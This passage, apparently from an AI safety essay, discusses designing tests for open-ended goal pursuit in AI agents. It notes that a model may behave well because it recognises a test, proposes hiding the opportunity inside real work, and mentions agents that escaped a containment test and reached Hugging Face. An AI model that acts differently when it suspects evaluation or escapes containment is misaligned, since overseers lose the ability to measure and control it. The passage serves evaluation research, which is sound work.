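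A reassuring result would be harder to interpret, because a model that recognised the test might stop on time for the same reason that the coin collector might behave well in training. Researchers could look for signs of this in the model's reasoning, or hide the opportunity inside real work, where an agent has less reason to suspect a test. Developers already run broad alignment assessments before a release, such as the one in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, and they could add spare time at the end of an ordinary job with little extra work. The experiment that deliberately trains a model needs more care, because it means building an agent that may want something without limit, and the agents that reached Hugging Face escaped a test that was supposed to contain them.
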